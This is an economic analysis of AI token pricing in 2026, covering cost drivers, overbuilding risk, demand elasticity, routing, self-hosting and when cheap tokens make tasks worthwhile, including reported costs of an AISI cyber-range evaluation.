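Cheaper chips helped lower token prices in earlier years, but not much in 2026. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, shows that the rent for a given chip generally rose during the year while token prices fell. New chips still make more tokens per dollar than old ones, though.

Better software explains part of the fall. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote some of the software that runs it, which cut the cost of serving the model by 20%, and that experiments it ran made token generation over 15% more efficient. *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna* says the July price cuts pass on these gains. If both gains apply fully to Luna and don't overlap, they lower its cost by about 30%. That would justify cutting the input price from $1.00 to $0.70, but OpenAI cut it to $0.20.

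OpenAI also credits better routing of requests and models that complete tasks more directly. Working more directly reduces the number of tokens per task but doesn't make each token cheaper, so it can't explain the rest of the price cut. Competition probably explains much of it. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI was under pressure from cheaper Chinese models when it made the cut, only three weeks after launching GPT-5.6. Woolf points out that at the old price, Luna would have done worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task.

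More efficient models probably played a larger part in Anthropic's September cuts. Woolf quotes the company as saying that Opus 5.5 needs less computing than Opus 5 and is priced accordingly. A technician quoted by Global Times said that DeepSeek's V4 series uses 27% as much computing as the previous generation. If prices fell in proportion, this saving alone would cut the price of tokens by a factor of 3.7.

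Sellers can also cut prices by accepting thinner margins, and Anthropic's 85% serving margin in the first half of 2026 left room for large cuts. Unlike better software, thinner margins can lower prices only until the margin is gone. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores. Some of that gap may be profit that competition can remove, though customers may also be paying for qualities the tests don't measure.

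Spare capacity explains off-peak and batch discounts, but it is unlikely to explain a general fall in prices while chip rents were rising.

### How much is due to investment?

Research spending lowers the cost of a token by paying for better chips, software and models. Construction spending adds machines, but more machines of the same kind don't make each token cheaper to produce. A thousand of the example servers, fully loaded, produce tokens at 22 cents per million, the same as one server. Large providers save money through discounts and by keeping their machines busier, but they already have most of those savings.

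Construction mainly affects how far above cost a seller can set its price. Phillips cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that the largest US cloud companies will spend $800 billion on capital projects in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027. Rents still rose in 2026, so construction had not yet caught up with demand. Without that construction, rents would have risen further, leaving OpenAI and Anthropic less room to cut prices.

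Construction itself therefore probably caused little of the fall in token prices in 2026. It could lower prices much more if companies build more machines than customers need.

### If companies build too much

A glut develops if demand grows more slowly than total capacity:

growth in demand < growth in machines × growth in output per machine

If the number of machines doubles in a year and algorithms improve by the factor of 3.22 estimated above, demand for the same quality of work must grow more than 6.4-fold to keep the machines equally busy. On OpenRouter, paid tokens grew 52-fold between early January and late November, but many of the extra tokens were cache reads, which take little computing. Spending grew 8.4-fold. Computing use probably grew by a factor between those two, which would have been enough to prevent a glut. But OpenRouter is one fast-growing company, and its customers'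 spending has not kept pace with their token use since early October.

In a glut, competition between owners of idle machines could push prices far below the example server's full cost of 22 cents per million tokens. Prices could fall towards its running cost, which is 1.3 cents for electricity alone, or 5.5 cents including site and maintenance.

Something similar happened to telecom companies around 2000. They borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre for internet traffic that grew more slowly than they expected, and much of the fibre was unused when the boom ended. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. New investors later bought 61.5% of the company for $250 million. They could sell capacity far more cheaply than the original owners because they didn't have to recover the cost of building the network.

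If the owner of an example server went bankrupt and a new owner bought it for $100,000, the full cost of its tokens would fall from 22 to 9.7 cents per million. The first owner or its lenders would lose the other $300,000, and would unintentionally pay part of the cost of customers' cheap tokens.

Tokens made cheap in this way would probably not stay cheap for as long as bandwidth did. Fibre lasts for decades, costs little to run, and can carry more data when its owner replaces the equipment at each end. Chips use a lot of power and lose most of their value within several years. Once demand caught up with the old machines, no one would buy new ones until token prices were again high enough to cover their full cost.

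Investors are already worried about low token prices. Roytburg reports a Morgan Stanley warning that such prices could endanger up to $300 billion of bonds that pay for data centres. The data-centre owners most at risk are companies that borrowed to build before they had tenants.

### If chips stay scarce

Scarcity could also keep prices well above the cost of electricity. In *There's not enough AI*, Tunguz considers what would happen if AI doubled in price. He cites sold-out chips and the output price of Google's top model, which rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations, though each generation was also a better model.

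In his November article, Phillips argues that providing AI is likely to get more expensive because borrowing costs are rising and local opposition to data centres is growing. For the example server, raising the cost of capital from 10% to 15% adds only 2 cents per million tokens. A shortage of chips or memory could add more. If it raised the server's price by half, to $600,000, a million tokens would cost 31 cents. One year of algorithmic progress at the estimated rate would still bring that below 10 cents for the same quality of work. Shortages could raise prices at fixed quality for long only if they increased costs faster than algorithmic progress reduced them, or let sellers widen their margins.

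Phillips also argues that because rents have risen while token prices have fallen, the industry is selling further and further below cost. That conclusion doesn't follow, because chips are rented by the hour and have been producing more tokens per hour. According to Ornn, the rent of a B200 rose 34% between early September and late November. In SemiAnalysis' tests, a GB300 running DeepSeek V4 Pro produced about two and a half times as many tokens per hour in November as in August. If a rented B200 had improved as much, its cost per token would have fallen by almost half. Anthropic's accounts are also hard to reconcile with Phillips's claim, at least for the first half of the year.

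### Are DeepSeek's prices close to the cost of electricity?

After DeepSeek cut its prices in May, an unnamed industry insider told Global Times that they were approaching the cost of the electricity needed to generate the tokens. The article says that V4 Flash cost as little as 0.02 yuan, or about 0.28 cents, per million tokens. According to Woolf, that is the price of a cache read. New input cost 14 cents per million tokens, and output cost 28 cents, a hundred times the price of a cache read.

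The output price was about 21 times the example server's electricity cost of 1.3 cents. V4 Flash is a small model, so its electricity may cost even less.

Cache reads take so little work that they need a different comparison. In SemiAnalysis' agent benchmark, each GB300 running V4 Pro processed about 80,000 tokens per second, nearly all of them cache reads. If the chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, like each chip in the example server, its electricity costs 12 cents an hour, or 0.04 cents per million tokens. DeepSeek charged roughly eight times as much for V4 Pro's cache reads, at 0.025 yuan, or about 0.35 cents, per million tokens. DeepSeek's own chips may be less efficient, so the true ratio could be considerably lower. But the insider's remark is wrong about output tokens by a wide margin, and DeepSeek raised its prices within a few months anyway.

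### Forecasts and what they assume

The simplest forecast assumes that an earlier trend will continue. The table shows how long a tenfold price drop would take at each of the rates above, and how long GPT-6.1 Sol's output price would take to fall from $10 to 1.3 cents.

| Trend | Yearly fall | Tenfold fall | From $10 to 1.3 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, GPT-4's science score | 40-fold | 0.6 years | 1.8 years |
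| Gundlach and colleagues, fast end | 10-fold | 1.0 years | 2.9 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, slow end | 5-fold | 1.4 years | 4.1 years |
| Algorithms alone | 3.2-fold | 2.0 years | 5.7 years |
| Du, economy models | 1.9-fold | 3.7 years | 10.5 years |
| Du, mid-tier models | 1.6-fold | 5.1 years | 14.8 years |

The last column isn't a forecast of free tokens. If GPT-6.1 Sol's output tokens cost as much to produce as the example server's, 22 cents per million, their price would fall to that full cost a little over halfway through each of these periods. After that, the price could keep falling only if the tokens became cheaper to make or investors accepted losses. The electricity needed per token would probably fall over time, so the 1.3 cents could drop too.

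The trends are more useful for forecasting one year ahead. Output from Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million tokens. If prices at fixed quality fall 3.2-fold to 10-fold, output of similar quality should cost between $4 and $12 per million tokens by the end of 2027. This assumes that algorithms keep improving at the rate of recent years and that several companies can match today's best model. The best model of late 2027 may still cost about as much as Fable 5.2 does now.

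Progress could also speed up. OpenAI says that as its models get better at working on their own, they will find efficiency gains faster. The 20% saving from software that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote is an early example, but it is small compared with the yearly falls in the table.

Falling revenue could slow price cuts. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, says token prices fell 13-fold in a year and argues that customers are responding less and less to lower prices. If price cuts no longer increase use enough to raise revenue, sellers have less reason to keep cutting, though competitors may force them to.

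According to Tangermann, the analysis firm Gartner calculated in April that AI companies would have to earn nearly $2 trillion a year by 2029 for the investment in data centres to pay off. It also calculated that, with a 10% profit on each token, usage would have to grow 50,000- to 100,000-fold by 2030. The required growth depends heavily on that margin, because a company with a higher margin has to sell fewer tokens. If usage falls far short, prices are more likely to follow the path of fibre after 2000.

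AI companies may also stop charging by the token, the unit these forecasts use. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a conference in September that she would like business customers to pay only for completed work, Roytburg reports. The price of a completed task could then stay the same while the tokens used for it got cheaper, and customers would have no token price to follow.

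## Preparing for a rise in provider prices

If investors stopped covering AI companies' losses, some providers would have to charge more. Anthropic might need only a small increase, since its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was about 3% of revenue. Raising prices by a little over 3% would have covered that loss if customers had still bought as many tokens. A provider that can't raise new money may want a much larger increase, but if it charges more than customers are willing to pay, they will turn to something else.

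### What limits a price rise

The easiest alternative is usually another laboratory. Economists measure how concentrated a market is by adding up the squares of the companies' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Du finds that the score for language models fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, which is like going from two equal companies to five. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 6.3% of businesses in Ramp's data paid SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok models, in October, up from 4.1% a month earlier. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, expects this to put more pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices.

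A customer with one kind of work may have fewer choices. Demirer and colleagues calculated the same score for separate uses on OpenRouter in 2025. Programming, health and marketing each scored between 3,000 and 5,000, which is about what the score would be if two or three companies split the work equally.

Competition mainly restrains a company from raising its prices when its rivals keep theirs steady. If investors pulled back from the whole industry, every laboratory would need more revenue at once, and each could charge more with less fear of being undercut.

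Hosts of open-weight models put a firmer limit on prices because they have no research to pay for. A host whose machines resemble the example server and are 60% busy covers its costs at 37 cents per million output tokens. If one host charges far more than that, others can offer the same model for less. But a shortage of chips would raise costs for all of them. Investors also pay for much of the research behind open-weight models. If developers stopped publishing new ones, hosts could keep offering the old ones, but these would gradually fall behind.

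Buying a closed model from a different cloud company doesn't help you avoid a price rise. Demirer and colleagues found that a closed model costs almost exactly the same wherever it is sold, probably because the developer's contracts require it. They also found that prices for the same open-weight model vary widely.

The last limit on provider prices is the option to self-host. A customer with enough steady work won't keep paying much more than its own machines would cost, but it may need months to buy them and get them running.

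### Where only the best model will do

Hosts and self-hosting limit the price of a closed model only if an open-weight model can do the same work. For a single task, the most a customer should pay for the closed model is

highest price = price of the alternative + extra failure rate × cost of a failure

Suppose an open-weight model does a task for 10 cents but fails on two more tasks in every hundred than a closed model does. If each failure costs $20 to fix, the closed model is worth up to 50 cents per task. If each failure costs $2,000 to fix, the closed model is worth up to $40.10 per task, and it would still be worth up to $40 if the open-weight model were free.

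Many businesses pay for the best models. *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (Kharazian, 2026) defines frontier models as those that cost more than $15 per million output tokens. These models account for 25% of a business's AI spending soon after it starts buying AI, and 64% by its 21st month. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models processed about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, although they cost six times as much as open ones on average.

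Open-weight models have since taken most of OpenRouter's tokens, but Kharazian puts their share of business spending on AI at only about 1%, not counting self-hosting. The two figures cover different customers, and the first is a share of tokens rather than dollars. If open-weight tokens cost a tenth as much as closed ones, 1% of spending would buy about 9% of the tokens.

Kharazian argues that open-weight models still hold prices down far more than one would expect from their market share, just as low-cost airlines hold down the big carriers' fares. OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest model by 80% in July, which fits this argument. Prices of the best models fell much less in 2026, which makes sense if open-weight models can't yet replace them. Du found no clear trend in the prices of top models up to March.

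### What owning a server insures against

Suppose a firm uses 15 billion tokens a month on an open-weight model that the example server can run. The server and its staff cost about $20,000 a month, whatever hosts charge.

| API price per million tokens | Monthly API bill | Monthly saving from owning |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $7,500 | –$12,500 |
| $1.00 | $15,000 | –$5,000 |
| $1.33 | $20,000 | $0 |
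| $2.00 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| $4.00 | $60,000 | $40,000 |

Buying the server works like insurance because the firm gains if prices rise and loses if they fall. If the API price were either $1 or $4 for the server's whole life, buying would save money on average if the chance of $4 was more than one in nine.

The firm can limit its losses if prices fall. About $8,800 of the $20,000 monthly cost is for hardware the firm has already bought. It can avoid the other $11,200 by switching the server off and giving the staff other work. At $1 per million tokens, the API would cost $15,000 a month, so the firm would have saved money by not buying the server, but it should keep using it because running it costs only $11,200. Below about 75 cents, it should switch the server off and pay a host. It then loses $8,800 a month, less whatever it gets from selling or renting out the machine.

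If prices fall steadily, buying a server would cost the firm more than using a host. If the API price starts at $2 and halves every year, close to the rate Du found for economy models, the firm would pay a host about $700,000 over five years. If it instead buys the server, uses it for two years and then switches to a host, it would pay about $950,000.

An open-weight model would probably cost $4 only in a severe chip shortage, because otherwise other hosts would undercut that price. A shortage would also raise the rent the firm could charge for its server. Owning the server therefore protects the firm mainly against a chip shortage. It doesn't protect the firm against a rise in the price of a closed model that it can't replace.

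The server also does not protect the firm against a fall in its own use. If the API price stays at $2 but the firm needs only 7.5 billion tokens a month, owning the server costs $5,000 a month more than paying a host. The firm would lose the same amount if its use stayed the same and the price halved.

### What customers did in 2026

Businesses have shown that they can move large sums between OpenAI and Anthropic. In early December 2025, OpenAI received 60% of first-time buyers' spending on the two companies, but by March Anthropic was receiving over 73%, according to Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026), which uses Ramp's data. In November, businesses' spending fell by 6.2% on OpenAI and rose by 5.5% on Anthropic. Kharazian told Phillips that this spending is "not particularly sticky" and that a new model can shift billions of dollars in a month. These shifts don't show that customers would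 move over price, since many of them were probably following the better model.

Others turned to Chinese models, a trend that PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026) linked to rising AI fees in June. According to 凤凰网's *扛不住了，从4.5%到46%，美企正在悄悄倒向中国AI* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of a CNBC report, Chinese models processed 4.5% of the tokens that American companies bought through OpenRouter in the first half of 2025. From February 2026 their share was above 30% every week, peaking at 46%. The article also reports that Lindy, an AI start-up, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June and expected to save millions of dollars within months.

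Larger companies moved only part of their work. PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026) reported in August that AT&T, the American telecom company, had cut the cost of coding and some other tasks by up to 56% by sending employees' requests to cheaper models. By October it was running about 40% of its AI work on open models and aimed to reach 70% within a year, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times. AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day, so a rise of 10 cents per million tokens would cost it $1.6 million a year. The Information's *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills* reports that AT&T plans to keep employees' spending on Anthropic and OpenAI flat in the coming years, so it isn't leaving closed models.

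In January, the dating app Tinder was using language models at a rate that would cost about $1 million a year. By July, the annual rate was $10 million. Price rises early in the year could explain only a small part of this increase, so Tinder must have been using far more tokens or choosing more expensive models. It now sends some of its users' requests to open-weight models. Its technology chief, Vinay Kuruvila, considers today's best closed models good enough for about 90% of Tinder's tasks. If open-weight models become as good as those, Tinder will have little reason to pay more for closed models on these tasks.

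Such companies were still unusual. According to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, 5.8% of businesses that spent money on AI in June used platforms that host many models, and 96.4% of those also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. They spent a median of $248 per employee on AI that month, 23 times as much as the typical business. Most therefore seem to have added cheap models without replacing their existing ones. In Kulp's *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (2026), a PwC engineer said in August that clients often asked about open-weight models but weren't yet using them at scale.

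Some businesses saved money without changing supplier. Some companies told Ramp they had made a mid-range model the default for all staff. In Ramp's data, the frontier models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% by early September.

### How demand responds to price

Economists measure customers' response to a price with its elasticity, the percentage change in use that follows a 1% change in price. If the elasticity ε is constant,

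new use / old use = (new price / old price)^ε

At an elasticity of –1, doubling the price halves use and leaves revenue unchanged. If the elasticity is closer to zero, a price rise increases revenue.

Demirer and colleagues estimated it for open-weight models on OpenRouter, where several hosts sell the same model at different prices. They had 32,539 observations, each covering one model at one host on one day, and compared the tokens sold with the price, allowing for speed and other features of the service. The result depends on what they compare:

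| Comparison | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| All models on the same day | –0.55 |
| Hosts of the same model | –1.08 |
| The same, allowing for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity | –1.11 |

The first estimate is too close to zero because better models cost more and also attract more customers. Demirer and colleagues prefer the last estimate, which has a margin of error from about –0.7 to –1.5.

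At a price elasticity of –1.11, a host that doubles its price loses 54% of its use and 7% of its revenue, but its profit may still rise. Suppose it sells a billion tokens at $1 per million, and each million costs 40 cents to serve. Its profit is $600. At $2 per million, it sells 463 million tokens and makes $741. The estimate comes from day-to-day changes, though, and a customer who ignores a price rise this week may move within a few months. If customers didn't move later, competition from other hosts would limit prices only weakly. OpenRouter's software also routes many requests, partly by price, so the estimate reflects this routing as well as customers' decisions.

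If all providers raise their prices together, customers can't avoid the increase by switching. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect total demand to respond much less to price than demand for a single host does. If the elasticity of total demand were –0.5, for example, doubling every price would cut use by 29% and raise the industry's revenue by 41%. The response would probably be larger over several years, as businesses found ways to use fewer tokens.

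*Tokens Aren't Fungible*, a separate analysis of OpenRouter data by whoisnnamdi, also finds an elasticity of almost exactly one (ignoring the minus sign), and reports that price explains only 18% of the variation in a given model's use. The two results are weak evidence about the wider market, because OpenRouter handles just under 1% of it, by Nagle and Yue's estimate, and its customers can change models more easily than most.

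Ramp's data cover a broader group of American businesses. Phillips reports that in August and September, these businesses' token use rose while prices fell, and their spending stayed flat. A price elasticity of –1 would produce this pattern, but use was probably growing for other reasons too, so the response to price was probably weaker than that.

### Comparing the options

The firm with 15 billion tokens a month could prepare in several ways. The table gives its monthly cost if its current provider's price halves from $2, stays the same or doubles, assuming chip rents and other models' prices don't change.

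| | API price $1 | API price $2 | API price $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep paying the API price | $15,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Send 80% of tokens to a 20-cent model | $5,400 | $8,400 | $14,400 |
| Sign a contract at $1.80 | $27,000 | $27,000 | $27,000 |
| Rent eight H100s, with staff | $24,300 | $24,300 | $24,300 |
| Own the example server, with staff | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

Routing, or sending easy work to a cheaper model, costs the least at all three prices. It can also save a lot on hard projects. The coding company Cursor estimated the cost of building a web browser from scratch at just over $10,000 with GPT-5.5 alone, and at $1,339 with the work split between its own model and Claude Opus 4.8, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026).

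Routing fails when the cheaper model makes expensive mistakes or when software can't identify the easy requests. In the coding study described earlier, the open-weight model needed more repairs even on small changes. Switching models in the middle of a job can also waste money because one model can't use another's stored results, so it is usually better to route whole jobs than single steps. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, reading the stored text with GPT-6.1 Sol costs 1 cent, while processing it for the first time with a model priced at 15 cents per million input tokens costs 1.5 cents.

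A firm can switch models quickly only if its software is portable. The firm needs a single place in its code where it chooses the model, a set of real tasks with known good answers, and regular tests of at least one alternative. In May, Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* called the cost of switching between the two companies' coding models "minimal". The cost is likely to be higher for a product with instructions written and tested for one model. Many firms also have little practice at switching. Demirer and colleagues found that about half of the firms on Microsoft's cloud in mid-2025 used a single model, and most of the others did over 90% of their work on one. According to Kharazian (2026), 16% of businesses were paying both OpenAI and Anthropic by February 2026, twice as many as a year earlier. Portability costs little and protects a firm if one provider raises its prices,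 but it doesn't help if all of them do.

A fixed-price contract covers that case, and it can include a closed model, but the customer may be stuck paying the old price after prices fall. In *The Build-vs-Buy LLM Infrastructure Decision Most Teams Get Wrong*, the engineer Tian Pan gives the example of Llama 3 70B on Amazon's cloud, which costs about $24 an hour on demand and $13 with a six-month commitment. The commitment saves money if the customer needs the model more than 54% of the time. If the on-demand price then halves to $12, the customer pays more than someone who made no commitment, even if they use the model constantly. A clause that passes on later price cuts would avoid this, if the provider agrees to one.

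A contract also protects a customer only while the provider stays in business. If investors abandon a loss-making provider, it may go bankrupt and leave its customers to buy tokens elsewhere at the new, higher price. A subscription gives even less protection. ChinaTechNews.com reports that the infrastructure company Telnyx used a plan costing $200 per employee to run 1,000 AI agents on one of Anthropic's best models, until Anthropic barred third-party tools from such plans.

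Renting chips lets a firm try self-hosting before it buys. At October's H100 rent of $2.74 an hour, eight chips and the same staff cost about $4,300 a month more than owning the example server. A six-month trial costs an extra $26,000, but the firm learns how many tokens it uses and can stop if API prices fall. However, rents could rise along with API prices. If rents doubled, the firm would pay about $40,300 a month for chips and staff, so renting gives little protection against a chip shortage.

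A firm that needs several servers can own enough for its steady demand and buy tokens from a host at busy times. Once it has the staff, another server's tokens cost 22 cents per million divided by its utilisation. At an API price of p dollars per million, the server is worth owning if

utilisation > 0.222 / p

At an API price of 50 cents per million tokens, a server is worth buying if it would be busy more than 44% of the time. If a second server would be 60% busy and a third only 20%, the firm should buy the second and pay a host to handle the remaining work. The third becomes worth buying if the API price rises above $1.11 per million tokens.

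Tian Pan describes a financial technology company whose API bill reached $60,000 a month, so it moved everything to its own system, which cost $85,000 a month. It then cut the cost to $8,000 a month by running 600,000 simple requests a day on its own system and sending 5,000 difficult ones to paid APIs. Pan doesn't name the company and elsewhere gives its earlier bill as $47,000, so the exact saving is uncertain.

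Pan recommends self-hosting routine work once the API bill passes $50,000 a month, a level Pan associates with 100 million tokens or more. But 100 million tokens cost only $200 at $2 per million, so a firm should go by its bill rather than its token count.

Splitting the work this way fails if the host is short of capacity when the firm needs it. Businesses in the same region tend to be busy at the same hours. At those hours a host may respond slowly, refuse requests or charge more, as DeepSeek does on weekdays. The firm also has to run the same version of the model in both places, or its customers may get different answers at busy times.

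## Deciding what becomes worth doing when tokens are cheap

A firm that has found a good price for its tokens still has to choose which jobs to give the model. A job is worth trying if

value of success × chance of success > tokens + tools + checking

The costs are for one attempt. Tools include software, data and computer time, and checking includes the time of anyone who reads the result. If an undetected mistake would do damage, the expected damage belongs on the right-hand side too.

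Suppose a success is worth $50, and each attempt costs $1 in tokens, $1 in tools and $10 of an employee's time. The job is profitable if the model succeeds more than 24% of the time. If tokens were free, that threshold would fall to 22%.

### A hundred thousand documents

A company wants to find unusual clauses in 100,000 old contracts of 5,000 tokens each, so the model has to read 500 million tokens. The model flags 2% of the contracts, and an employee who costs $60 an hour spends three minutes on each flagged contract.

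| | At $2 per million tokens | At 2 cents per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $1,000 | $10 |
| Checking 2,000 contracts | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Total | $7,000 | $6,010 |

A hundredfold fall in the token price cuts the total cost by 14%, from $7,000 to $6,010. This changes the decision only for a company that values the results at between those two amounts. Using a model instead of an employee saves far more, since an employee who spent three minutes on every contract would cost $300,000.

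More accurate flagging would also save more money than cheaper tokens would. If the model flagged only 1% of the contracts without missing more of the unusual clauses, checking would cost $3,000 less. To get there, the company could have the model reread each flagged contract ten times and drop those it usually clears. The 100 million tokens this takes would cost $200 at the higher price or $2 at the lower one, so it is worth trying at either price. Reading the whole collection ten times, to catch clauses that a single reading missed, would cost $10,000 or $100, so whether to do it could easily depend on the price.

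Cheap tokens make the most difference to jobs that nobody checks. Suppose the company also wants a one-line description of every contract to help staff search them, and nobody will check the descriptions because some errors are acceptable. If the descriptions are worth $500 to the company, the job becomes worth doing when the cost of the tokens falls from $1,000 to $10.

### When a machine can check the answer

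A company can also skip human checking when a computer can tell whether an attempt succeeded. The model can then keep trying until it gets the answer right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it takes 1/p attempts on average, so

cost per success = (tokens + tools + checking) / p

The table shows the cost per success for a hard problem that the model solves in 2% of attempts.

| | Tokens cost $1 per attempt | Tokens cost 1 cent per attempt |
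|---|---|---|
| A computer checks, at negligible cost | $50 | $0.50 |
| A person checks each attempt for $30 | $1,550 | $1,500.50 |

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. But a model that fails because it lacks some piece of knowledge will probably fail the next 50 times as well.

Mathematical proofs come closest to the first row. A proof assistant, such as the program Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. A mathematician still has to check that the statement in Lean is the one they wanted to prove, but only once, however many proofs the model tries.

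Software tests are a weaker check, because a program can pass every test and still fail in a case nobody thought to test. Running them also costs money. If a set of tests takes ten minutes on a computer that rents for $1 an hour, each attempt costs about 17 cents before counting tokens. Once the tokens for an attempt cost less than that, further cuts in token prices can't halve the total cost.

A recent test of hacking ability shows what such work costs in practice. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The models had to recover an administrator account's password hash (a scrambled form of the password), so success was easy to verify. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had no deliberately planted way in. The cost figures come from Constantin (2026),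 in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run on AISI's hardened cyber range took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, which comes to about $168 at $2.30 per million. At 2 cents per million, the same run would cost $1.46.

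GPT-5.6 Sol had the cheapest tokens of the three. Its output price in September was half of GPT-6.2 Astra's current price, but the model never succeeded, so lower prices alone would not have helped. A better model usually matters more than a cheaper one when a task is at the limit of what models can do.

Cheap retries matter most between those extremes, when a model succeeds only some of the time. AISI reported in April that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on an earlier, easier AISI network. At that rate, a success takes 3.3 attempts on average, and ten attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one.

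These costs come from a laboratory exercise. According to Zorz, AISI cautions that the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most companies' systems. A failed attack on a real network may alert its owner, so retrying there involves risk as well as the price of tokens.

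### What agents cost compared with people

Long jobs tend to need many more tokens, so a low price per token doesn't guarantee that an agent will be cheaper than a person. The philosopher Toby Ord tried to measure this in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), using a chart from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, mostly on software tasks. METR rates a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time.

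Ord divided the cost of reaching a given time horizon by the horizon itself, which gives a cost per hour of human work. People cost about $120 an hour by this measure. At their most economical, the agents ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. But they cost far more near the limit of their ability:

- Grok 4 rose from 40 cents to $13 an hour.
- GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 for two-hour ones.
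- o3 cost $350 an hour for tasks of an hour and a half, nearly three times as much as a person, and still failed half of them.

Models with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, agents will be able to do some jobs long before it makes economic sense to use them.

The absolute figures are probably too high. Ord was puzzled by the OpenAI models' costs, which METR seems to have estimated from the prices of an older, more expensive model. The method may also inflate the rates, because a budget large enough to reach a given time horizon has to cover some tasks much longer than that horizon. Dividing the whole budget by the horizon therefore overstates the cost of a typical task. The chart also covers only a few models, all now old.

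The Zero Energy results look much better for agents. A security specialist at $120 an hour would have to break into the network in 84 minutes to match GPT-6.2 Astra's $168. AISI gave no human time, but it spent five months designing, building and securing the network, so 84 minutes seems very unlikely. The cost of success also fell by 61% from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out less than three months later. The newer model's lower prices, especially for cache reads, and its much shorter runs probably both contributed. So Ord's warning may apply mainly to the first months after a model learns to do something new.

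A simple calculation shows why reliability matters so much for long jobs. Suppose an agent spends $2 on tokens for each hour the job would take a person, and its chance of avoiding a fatal mistake halves with every two of those hours. A computer checks the result, and the agent starts again whenever the result fails.

| Length of task for a person | Agent's chance of success | Agent's cost per success | Person's cost at $120 an hour |
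|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 50% | $8 | $240 |
| 8 hours | 6% | $256 | $960 |
| 16 hours | 0.4% | $8,192 | $1,920 |

The agent is cheaper for tasks of up to about 12 hours. If tokens cost a tenth as much, the limit rises to 18.5 hours. If the price stays the same but the agent can work twice as long before its chance of success halves, the limit rises to nearly 24 hours. Real agents don't always have to start again from nothing, so a firm that can check a long job in stages and keep the stages that are right will pay much less than the table shows.

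### When people have to check the answer

One example of work that people still check is that of a security operations centre, where analysts examine the alerts that a company's computers produce. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) models in detail whether such a centre should buy help from a language model.

The example centre receives 1,000 alerts a day. Existing software handles most of them, and about 208 reach an analyst. An analyst spends 10 minutes on a minor alert, 30 minutes on a medium one and an hour on a serious one. The analysts cost $59 to $101 an hour, which comes to about $4,800 a day.

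With a language model, an analyst needs 75% of the usual time when the answer is right, including the time to check it. When it is wrong, the analyst has wasted that time and must do the whole task by hand, which takes 175% of the usual time in total. If E is the model's accuracy,

analyst time with AI / analyst time without AI = 0.75E + 1.75(1 − E) = 1.75 − E

A model that is right less than 75% of the time therefore takes more of the team's time than it saves, even if its tokens are free. The table shows the formula's results for four of the paper's six kinds of model. All figures are shares of the $4,800.

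| Model | Accuracy | Analysts | Tokens or chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, paid by the token | 92% | 83% | 2.3% | 85% |
| Cheap, paid by the token | 87% | 88% | 0.1% | 88% |
| Inaccurate, paid by the token | 58% | 117% | 2.3% | 119% |
| Accurate, self-hosted | 88% | 87% | 20% | 107% |

The most accurate model uses about $111 worth of tokens a day, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Free tokens would raise the team's saving from about 15% to 17%. The team also has to pay the setup costs of training staff and changing its procedures. Casoria and colleagues ran each case 10,000 times with randomly varied inputs. Even with little uncertainty, they could be confident of a profit only if the setup costs, spread over three years, were less than about 10% of what the analysts cost.

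Automation changes the result far more than price does. If analysts spent no time on correct answers, the most accurate models could justify setup costs of 80% to 90%. But then nobody would review each answer, and a missed attack could be expensive. Casoria and colleagues use an average of $10.22 million for a data breach in the United States. At that cost, the fully automated centre breaks even if it misses one such attack about every seven years.

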